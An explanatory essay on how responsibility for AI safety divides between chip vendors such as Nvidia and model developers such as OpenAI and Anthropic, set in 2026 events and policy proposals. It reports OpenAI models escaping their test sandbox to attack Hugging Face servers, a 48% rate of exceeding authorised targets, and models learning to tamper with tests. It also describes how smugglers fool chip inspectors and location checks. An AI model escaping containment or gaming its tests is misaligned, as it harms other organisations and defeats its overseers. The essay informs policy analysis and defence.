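# Chip Vendors, Model Developers and Responsibility for AI Safety: Who Should Answer for What, and How to Weigh What Each Side Says

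## The companies, the hazards and the meanings of responsibility

Most of today's artificial intelligence depends on two kinds of company. Chip vendors, above all Nvidia and then AMD, design and sell the processors. Model developers, often called labs, train AI models on those processors and decide when and how to release them; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During 2026, leading figures on the two sides began to disagree openly about how dangerous AI is and who must keep it safe. Each side's revenue depends on the answer, so an outsider judging the matter, such as a legislator or an investor, cannot simply defer to whichever company sounds better informed. It helps to establish first who does what, which danger is at issue, and what "responsible" means.

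### From a chip to a user

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026, shows how many companies can contribute to one AI model. Nvidia designed the processors, from its Grace Blackwell generation, as chief executive Jensen Huang noted in a post included in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026). Nvidia owns no chip factories, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips to its designs. They are GPUs (graphics processing units), a type of chip first used for video games that also suits the arithmetic of AI. Seventy-two of them sit in one rack and work as a single machine.

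The racks went to Stargate, a data centre complex in Abilene, Texas. A chip vendor's hardware usually reaches a lab through a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and rents out computing power. At Abilene, the provider is Oracle and the tenant is OpenAI. OpenAI carried out its largest training run so far there, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. That is an outside estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the hours and by a rent of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour.

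Training adjusts a model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until its answers are good. Whoever has the weights can run the model. OpenAI does not release Astra's weights. It sells access through ChatGPT, through a programming interface for other companies' software, and through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on that interface, its customers rely on a supply chain that includes the bank, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and TSMC. Astra would not exist, at least in its present form, if any of the last four were missing. So we cannot decide who is responsible for a model just by asking who contributed to it.

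### Four hazards under one name

"AI safety" covers at least four hazards in this dispute, and a company can be careful about one and careless about another.

A model may act against its developer's intent. According to The Tribune's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for USD 12.93 billion*, between 9 and 13 July 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems, reached the internet and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The Tribune describes the attack as the first known case of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) breaking containment by themselves to compromise another company's working systems. OpenAI afterwards built an evaluation that sets a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target.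 The Tribune reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test and published the score itself. The drop from 48% to zero is real progress on the failure that the test imitates, but weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

In misuse, by contrast, the model does what its user wants, and the user wants something harmful. Hacking is the clearest example. Astra completed all of ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking ability, and OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reports. Such limits also hinder defenders, who need the same skills. Hugging Face dealt with the July attack partly by using Nvidia's version of a Chinese open-weight model, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging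 Face for $12.9 billion*. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights and run them on their own hardware, so neither Hugging Face nor an attacker needs permission to use one.

Another hazard is the theft of model weights. An intruder or disloyal employee who copies the file gets, for almost nothing, a model that Infobae estimates took at least half a billion dollars of computing to produce. The developer cannot supervise the copy. OpenAI can close the account of a ChatGPT user who plans a crime, but it has no such control over a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, and the thief can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. This hazard does not apply to open-weight models, because their developers give the weights away. The concern with those models is misuse.

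Finally, United States export rules restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to certain buyers and countries, chiefly China, and diversion is the movement of chips to those the rules forbid. For example, a front company in a third country might order servers and ship them on to a forbidden buyer. The concern is what the new owner will train or run on the chips, so how much diversion matters depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are. It also depends on how much one cares about a national lead in AI, a separate concern that is often also called safety.

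The hazards are connected in several ways. For instance, a thief can't use stolen weights without chips to run them. But a remedy for one hazard seldom does much for another. Even perfectly enforced export rules would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which came out of an American lab's own test, and servers could still be smuggled if every lab had perfect containment. So when an executive says that a company takes safety seriously, it is reasonable to ask which hazard they mean.

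### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several of its senses in the 1960s, and four matter here. A company can be responsible for a harm because it caused the harm or helped cause it. It can have a duty to prevent the harm, even if the harm never happens. It can deserve blame, which normally requires that it knew or should have known better and had a real choice. And it can owe compensation to the people who suffered.

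Someone is often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but isn't to blame for it. A lifeguard has a duty even on days when nobody gets into trouble. An employer often has to pay for damage caused by a careless employee, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

Suppose that two people discuss the July attack, and that the OpenAI models ran on Nvidia chips. One says Nvidia was partly responsible, because without the chips there would have been no models and no attack. The other says Nvidia was not responsible at all, because nobody there chose the test, built the sandbox or had any way of noticing that a model had left it. Each can accept all of the other's facts, because the first means that Nvidia helped to cause the attack and the second means that it doesn't deserve blame. If they said this instead of using the word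 "responsible", they would have nothing left to argue about. A real disagreement would begin only if the first speaker added that Nvidia has a duty to build chips that make such attacks harder. That claim depends on what a chip can do and at what cost, which they can't settle by clarifying their words.

A remark by Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, is similarly ambiguous. He attributed the attack to engineering mistakes, but the Hindustan Times report doesn't make clear whose. He may have been blaming OpenAI for poor containment or admitting that Hugging Face had fallen short in its duty to secure its own servers. The cause of the attack is the same on either reading, because OpenAI's models carried it out.

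Of the four senses, cause is the least useful in this dispute, because every supplier is a cause of what its customers do, including the utility that sells electricity to the data centre. Duty matters most to someone who wants to prevent the next accident, and it is the sense meant by "primary responsibility". A company has primary responsibility for a hazard if it has the duty to act first against that hazard and to answer first for what it did or failed to do. Answering means explaining itself to regulators, courts and the public, and submitting to their verdict.

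This definition assigns primary responsibility for each hazard rather than for AI as a whole, so one company may be primarily responsible for diversion and another for containment. It also allows others to have secondary duties and a third party to pay for the damage. In a rented flat, for example, the landlord must have the boiler serviced, and if it leaks, the landlord is the first who has to explain why. A tenant who smells gas must still open a window and telephone someone. An insurer may end up paying for the damage, though it was never responsible for maintaining the boiler.

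### Companies on both sides of the line

The chip vendor and the model developer are often the same firm, and the largest firms have been moving into each other's business. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) surveyed these moves at the start of December. The table combines that survey with company announcements and press reports.

| Company | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells more AI chips than any other company | Trains the Nemotron family and has released more than 500 models |
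| Google | Designs its own processors, TPUs, and had nearly 100 outside customers for them in November 2026 | Trains Gemini |
| Microsoft | Maia 200, in production by October 2026 | Introduced seven models of its own in June 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium | Trains Nova and, since 1 December 2026, the open-weight Ergo |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, for running models, in use inside the company | Trains the GPT series |
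| Anthropic | Is hiring a design team; has announced no chip and no date | Trains Claude |

Nvidia's position needs the most care. On 3 September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform with more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use the platform. Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet, although some reports in September implied that it did. The two companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which also mentions that Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the sale goes through,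 a chip vendor will run the site where much of the world downloads its open-weight models. It will be able to remove a dangerous model from the site, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

The labs have gone less far in the other direction. OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, on 24 June 2026. The chip does inference, the work of answering users after training, so it does not replace the Nvidia processors OpenAI used to train Astra. The project may still become large. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relays an unconfirmed report of talks about a site with some 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was building a chip design team and said it would keep using hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design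 Team For Claude, Hire Engineers* reports. Meta reportedly has a new chip of its own on the way, and the French lab Mistral is considering one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026).

"Chip vendor" and "model developer" are roles, and one company can hold both. When Nvidia releases a Nemotron model, it has whatever duties a developer has, and its chip business does not excuse it from them. Google likewise has a vendor's duties when it ships TPUs to an outside customer, however careful its researchers are with Gemini. The distinction is still useful because a company with both roles can answer for each separately, and some developers, such as Anthropic, sell no chips.

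### Why the question became pressing in September 2026

On 3 September, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced Astra and Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face. Three days later Huang declared on X that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual tasks, had arrived, and added that 400,000 GPUs were coming online next, about four times the number used for Astra. Many X users welcomed the post, as ASCII.jp noted, while several objected that Astra does not fully meet that definition. Whether or not Huang was right, such a claim from the head of the company that supplies the hardware made it hard to treat the dangers of very capable models as a topic for a later decade. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported on 15 September that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown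 while Huang dismissed such fears. Huang resigned on 12 November and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports, so his September statements are again those of a sitting chief executive.

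## What each side claims

Both sides have changed their demands since the argument began, and each often responds to an older or cruder version of the other's position. Judging the argument therefore starts with recording who claimed what, when and why. Nvidia's position comes mostly from Huang's interviews. The labs' fullest statements are the essays of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and a shorter essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI.

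### From June 2025 to November 2026

The exchange began after Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In June 2025, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. By Huang's account, Amodei believed that AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, saying that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. At the end of July, Amodei called the accusation an "outrageous lie", as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (2025). Nvidia responded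 by accusing him of lobbying for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are meant to govern, at the expense of open-source AI. This is a different charge because it concerns the effect of the rules Amodei wanted, and it could be true even if he never said what Huang attributed to him.

In the same interview, Amodei said it made him angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. Little more than a year later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons that arose after the interview: AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face that July. He changed his mind for stated reasons rather than contradicting himself, but anyone who quotes him should give the date.

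Huang's view of the danger has changed less. He told Axios in July 2026 that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*). At the All-In Summit in September, he called a 10% chance of extinction made up, according to ANI's *If you want safe AI make sure labs are in control*. Later that month, the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about a similar estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Huang called it irresponsible and recalled Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which had turned out badly. That failure is a reason to discount Hinton's forecasts, but it doesn't establish the right probability, and Huang's dismissal of the risk is also a forecast.

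Amodei's forecast is more specific. In September he wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July attack, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This is hard to refute because he said only that it could happen, but between March and September 2027 outsiders will be able to compare what models can do with what he said they might be able to do.

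### Huang's case

Huang has made his argument in interviews rather than in one document. Those he gave in September and October 2026 contain five premises.

1. Labs choose what to release. They are "companies with agency", he told Klein, and a chief executive who believes a product is unsafe can decide not to launch it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*.
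2. A company should not ship a product it cannot control, as Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports from the same conversation.
3. Existing law is enough. Companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, and governments should apply the laws they have.
4. Safety is engineering. Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, which means checking that a design works as intended, and 20% into design. Most labs put 80% into capability, he said, and he expects that balance to flip.
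5. Chips are general-purpose, so there is "a limit to the judgment" Nvidia applies to its customers' use of them, as he put it in The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*.

Huang concludes from these points that each lab must make its own models safe, and that it does not need a general AI law or an agreement with its rivals to do so.

He accepts some regulation. In September he said that "we don't need any new laws", according to Business Today, but he told Klein that he would add any missing rules for robotaxis. The two remarks are consistent if he wants rules for products that contain AI but not for models themselves. That would leave a gap, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were not part of a car or any other product with its own regulator.

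The premise about liability is weak when the economic damage is very small or very large, and strongest in between. Liability prevents harm by making companies expect to pay for it. By Amodei's account, the July attack did minimal economic damage, so a court would probably award little for it, however alarming the failure of containment was. A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would leave most companies owing more than they could pay, and the amount they couldn't pay would do little to deter them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants both regulation and liability, rather than either alone.

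Huang also accuses the labs of asking for new regulation while seeking relief from existing rules. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* confirms half of this, reporting that Amodei asked in September for an antitrust waiver so that labs could work together on safety. The request follows from his argument, since rivals who agree to develop more slowly may well be breaking antitrust law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials have said that AI firms, which they did not name, asked for liability shields. But in his essay of 30 November, Amodei argues that AI legislation should not weaken liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. Huang made his accusation two months before that essay, and it does not describe Anthropic's current published position on liability.

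The 80% figure is Huang's own estimate, as is the figure for the labs. Taken at face value, it shows that a mature industry can spend most of its effort on checking. But chip designers have a strong reason to check before manufacture, because they can't repair a flaw in silicon with a download. They also have a specification to check against, whereas nobody has a complete specification of what a language model should do in every situation. Klein raised a version of this problem when he asked what should happen if the labs don't know how to align their models, that is, how to make them pursue only what their developers intend. Huang answered that the labs should not release the models in that case, according to a detailed Chinese account of the interview by 冷眸 (2026), *黄仁勋最新访谈*.

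Klein pointed out that OpenAI was still testing the system that attacked Hugging Face and had not released it, so a rule against shipping unsafe products would not have prevented the attack. This is the most damaging objection to Huang's case as he usually states it, and his reply went somewhat beyond "don't ship". He said that a lab that knows what went wrong should find the cause and fix its process, but that if a lab says it cannot contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

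It isn't clear who "we" are. Huang also promised that Nvidia would close itself if it ever lost control of its work, which suggests that he expects owners to act. But a lab whose owners refused would carry on unless a government could close it, and that would be a greater power than the one Amodei asks for, which covers only individual models. Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Both men accept that a lab that can't control its work should stop, and neither says that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that point. They disagree about who has the right to decide whether a lab has reached it.

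At the All-In Summit, Huang said that third-party evaluators of AI would be no different from financial auditors, and agreed that there should be several, so that no single company could come under improper influence. American law requires listed companies to have independent auditors, so if the comparison holds, AI audits should be compulsory too. That would probably require a new law, and Huang says we don't need new laws. He may have meant only that labs should hire auditors voluntarily, but then a lab with something to hide could decline.

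### The labs' case

The labs' argument also has five premises. Anthropic holds all of them, and the other labs hold some.

1. AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and its capabilities may outrun the work of making it safe.
2. Competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone.
3. Independent testing of the most capable models should be mandatory.
4. The government should be able to block a model that fails.
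5. Democracies should restrict exports of advanced chips to their adversaries.

The first two appear in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies. The letter had 1,171 signatures in July and more than 1,300 by September, when Klein raised it with Huang. Signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* lists Nvidia among the signers' employers, so people within Nvidia may also disagree with each other.

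The letter's signers want Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to pace automated AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, instead presents the letter as a call for a slower pace. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, someone who doubts that a slowdown is necessary can still want the means to carry one out. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option, but weaker evidence that they want to use it now. Dina describes Huang's support for auditors as support for part of the letter, but the letter does not mention auditors.

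Amodei's proposals go further and have become stricter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that disclosure rules, which he had earlier thought right, were no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator must approve before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release, with safeguards against political favouritism.

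Few companies would have to comply. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic would have to comply and a small start-up would not, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's 2025 claim that Amodei wants nobody else to build AI.

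Like Huang's "don't ship", the June proposal's power to block releases would not have covered the models in the July attack, which were still being tested. Amodei had moved the controls to an earlier stage by 30 November, when he outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's. The government could block training as well as deployment if a model reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train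 future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

This fear links the demands for slower development and for export controls. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so every month of delay uses up part of a short lead. He hopes to preserve the lead by denying China chips and the machines that make them, and both he and OpenAI support pending bills that would help do this. Huang disagrees. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity", meaning that China could build strong models without Nvidia's help. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, observes that Huang would not acknowledge, even when asked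 repeatedly, that more powerful chips might strengthen China's capacity for cyberattacks. If Huang is right about Mythos, export controls can achieve less than Amodei hopes. But many more organisations can then afford to build a model with Mythos's hacking ability, which is a reason to worry more about misuse.

### Where the labs part ways

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman published theirs. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future,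 and they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

They proposed setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had introduced the idea a week earlier. He admitted that labs would struggle to compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A larger problem is that Altman and Brockman gave governments no specific role, and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke its commitments. Diario TI notes that Anthropic would leave the decision to the law, while OpenAI would leave it to an agreement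 among labs. A legislator who hears that "the labs want regulation" should ask which of these approaches the speaker means.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay but proposed peer review, in which the leading labs would test each other's models before release. He said this could begin at once and did not rule out a regulator later. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, but also a motive to exaggerate them or to be lenient with each other in return for the same treatment.

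Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an international standards body, which Altman, Musk and others endorsed. Google itself was more reserved about the employees' letter. It said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment on the letter, even though its chief AI scientist had signed it. The view of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is closer to Huang's than to Amodei's. He thinks labs don't need to slow down, because any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind.

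The vendors' case presented here is largely Nvidia's. Huang's statements don't commit other chip sellers such as AMD. Google also sells its own processors to outside customers, and the head of its AI lab calls for international standards.

### Does competition excuse a lab?

Suppose two labs each expect to lose a tenth of their customers if they alone delay a model for six weeks, and none if both delay. Each would like both to delay, but neither wants to delay first. The letter describes this situation, which explains why labs ask for common rules.

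Huang rejects the premise. He told Klein that nobody is forcing the labs to launch untested products, and that a company that isn't ready can wait. He is right that pressure isn't compulsion. The signers wrote only of "intense competitive pressure", and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since announced delays, which shows that a lab can slow down alone. Both companies described the delays as costly, and they may well be. A haulage firm also loses business if it sends its drivers home while its rivals let theirs work through the night. That is a good argument for a legal limit on driving hours, but it doesn't excuse the firm if one of its exhausted drivers hits somebody.

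A better argument for the labs is that one lab slowing down alone may achieve little. If the others carry on, the field may reach dangerous capabilities almost as soon, with the most cautious lab no longer at the front. The strength of this argument depends on the hazard. OpenAI could have prevented the July attack with a better sandbox, whatever its rivals were doing, so for failures of that kind Huang's answer is sufficient and "we cannot slow alone" is no excuse. It is a much better answer to the question of why Anthropic doesn't stop AI from improving itself across the industry, because Anthropic can't do that by itself.

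Amodei's own theory of progress complicates the labs' position. He founded Anthropic on the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company shows that safe practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. If that race were strong enough, labs would need little help from government, as Zuckerberg believes. Amodei answers that competition also drives a race to the bottom, which his strategy counteracts but does not eliminate. His answer is consistent, but it makes the case for legislation depend on which race is stronger, and his evidence for the strength of the race to the top is mainly anecdotes about recruitment.

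Klein objected that Huang trusts the labs to police themselves. A company in a race has a reason to judge its product ready, and may be unable to tell whether it is. Huang can point to auditors, courts and, in the extreme case, closure. But auditors can't overrule a lab that may decline to hire them, and courts usually act after the damage. The same objection applies to OpenAI's agreement among labs and to Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026) presses it against Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei concedes in his November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Of the three, his proposal answers Klein best, provided that the outside testers can stop a model. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined lab would find hard to game.

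### Does refusing a customer concede a duty?

In October 2026 an interviewer asked Huang whether Nvidia would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he said, adding that Nvidia would talk to the developer first. This seems to conflict with his view that safety is the labs' job.

By saying that Nvidia would cut off an unsafe developer, Huang has in effect accepted a limited duty to do so. He could reply that a shop can refuse a customer without having a duty to, but that position is difficult to hold. Nvidia would presumably refuse because it knew that further sales would contribute to serious harm, and a company that knows this and can stop selling has the ordinary grounds for a duty. A hardware shop needn't ask why somebody wants a knife, but it mustn't sell one to a man who has just said he is going to stab someone. Nvidia's duty is secondary to the developer's,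 begins only when Nvidia knows of the danger, and is compatible with "a limit to the judgment" that Nvidia applies.

The concession commits Nvidia to very little in practice. Huang gave no test for what counts as unsafe and no way for Nvidia to detect it. He also thinks present fears are exaggerated, so he may never find a customer he would cut off. He could fairly reply that a chip company would hold an alarming amount of power if it inspected its customers' research and withheld hardware from those it disliked, and that the labs would be the first to object.

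But chips being general-purpose can't be the whole reason for expecting so little of Nvidia. GPT-6 Astra and Claude are general-purpose too, and Huang holds their developers responsible for what they do. If developers should be more responsible than vendors, it must be because they can see and change things that vendors can't.

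## What a chip vendor can control and what only a developer can

A developer can influence a model at every stage, from choosing its training data to withdrawing it. A chip vendor has most of its power before it delivers the chips, and afterwards depends mainly on software that the customer agrees to install. The cloud provider between them can see some things that neither can, and can cut off a customer within minutes.

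### What the developer controls

The developer decides what a model learns from. It can filter the training data to remove instructions for making pathogens, and it chooses the objective, the measure used in training to judge which answers are better. But its control over the result is indirect. If a developer rewards a coding model whenever its programs pass their tests, the model may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. The developer can't reliably tell which by inspecting the model's billions of weights.

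A developer tests its model before release, which works well for finding common faults but poorly for rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. A developer that tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the fault will appear about 100 times daily. Testers can try to provoke rare faults, but only the kinds they have thought of.

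Testing dangerous abilities also requires containment, a safe place to run the tests. Containment is hardest for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Nvidia (2026), announcing a safety platform for agents, attributes this year's escapes to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions rather than to one new capability. A sandbox with no connections would be safer, but testing whether an agent can do useful work requires giving it tools, each of which is a possible escape route.

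Once a model is on sale, a developer that controls access to it can record requests, screen them with other models and close accounts. But a careful attacker can split a plan into requests that each look innocent, or spread them over several accounts.

A developer protects the weights by restricting who can access them, encrypting them in storage and limiting how fast data can leave its network. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte. If the network lets out only one gigabyte an hour, copying the model takes about six weeks. The limit gives security staff time to notice the copying, but it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

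Finally, a developer can withdraw a model if it has kept the weights private. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, so it has to rely on its training choices and tests.

### Why the chip reveals so little of this

A GPU receives numbers and instructions for multiplying and adding them. Suppose two companies retrain the same model on the same type of chip, one to make it refuse requests for help with biological weapons and the other to make it stop refusing. The arithmetic, electricity use and running time could all be the same. Only the training examples would differ, and the GPU receives those as numbers too.

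An accident in October 2026 showed outsiders what can be read from the hardware. The security firm Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs whose owners had left a monitoring tool open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Anyone could read data such as each chip's exact model, its unique identifier and how busy it was (nearly 60% were idle). A stranger could learn that a server contained eight busy Blackwell chips, but not whether they were being used to design a drug or write malware.

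rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes metering chip use to detect breaches of the rules without revealing sensitive data. A meter could show that somebody had probably trained a large model, but finding out whether that model deceives its users would still depend on its developer's tests.

### Refusing a sale and vetting the buyer

A vendor's simplest means of control is refusing to sell. Nvidia's general counsel put the Singapore company Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China, though it was still investigating. Nvidia's refusal blocks new sales to Megaspeed but doesn't retrieve or disable chips the company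 already has.

Refusing to supply a lab is more complicated, because labs often rent their chips. If Nvidia decided OpenAI was unsafe and refused to sell to it, OpenAI could still use the Nvidia processors at Oracle's data centre in Abilene. To stop that, Nvidia would have to pressure Oracle, and its only leverage would be Oracle's future orders.

A vendor has to know who its buyers are to refuse the right ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes checks on where a chip ends up, who uses it and what they use it for. A vendor can do the first two reasonably well for its direct customers, but it may know nothing after a chip is resold. Huang told the Senate that the smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer".

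Smugglers buy servers through shell companies, which send the relabelled servers on to China and then disappear. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says such shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a dishonest buyer can also deceive visiting inspectors by filling the racks with replica servers that don't work and sending the real ones elsewhere.

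### Repairing the vendor's own software

A vendor also writes the firmware inside its chips and the drivers that let other programs use them, and it can repair flaws in both. The monitoring tool that Lava studied, which is also vendor software, had a flaw that let an attacker crash the monitoring without logging in, and Nvidia fixed this in a new version. The fix helps only customers who install it, and it doesn't change how a model behaves or stop a chip from running a dangerous one.

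### Encrypted computation with attestation

A vendor can offer more protection against the theft of weights. A developer that rents machines normally has to trust the people who run the data centre, since someone with control of a server can read its memory. Encrypted computation, which the industry calls confidential computing, removes much of the need for that trust. It depends on attestation, a signed message from the hardware that proves which chip and software are running.

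1. During manufacture, the vendor stores a private key in each chip. The key is supposed never to leave it.
2. Before a developer uses a rented machine, the chip calculates digital fingerprints of its own firmware and settings and signs them with the key.
3. A checking service verifies the signature, compares the fingerprints with reference values that the vendor recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.
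4. After a pass, the developer sends the chip the key to the encrypted weights, over a connection that nobody else can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory and computes there. The data-centre operator sees only encrypted data going in and out.

Nvidia runs the check in the second and third steps daily or on demand for customers with its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of the older Hopper chips can't use it.

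The method protects the weights from Oracle's staff, for example, but not from a dishonest OpenAI employee who already has the decryption key. It also certifies the software on the chip, not how the model behaves, so a model trained to write malware could pass all five steps.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

The same private key can help to show where a chip is. The most promising method measures a delay. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* notes that satellite positioning is impractical in data centres. An internet address proves little, because an operator can route traffic through another country.

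A landmark server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server records how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within about 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server, assuming the whole link is fibre. Radio through air travels at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a radio link might answer in time from farther away. Even then, the chip must be within 5 × 300 = 1,500 km.

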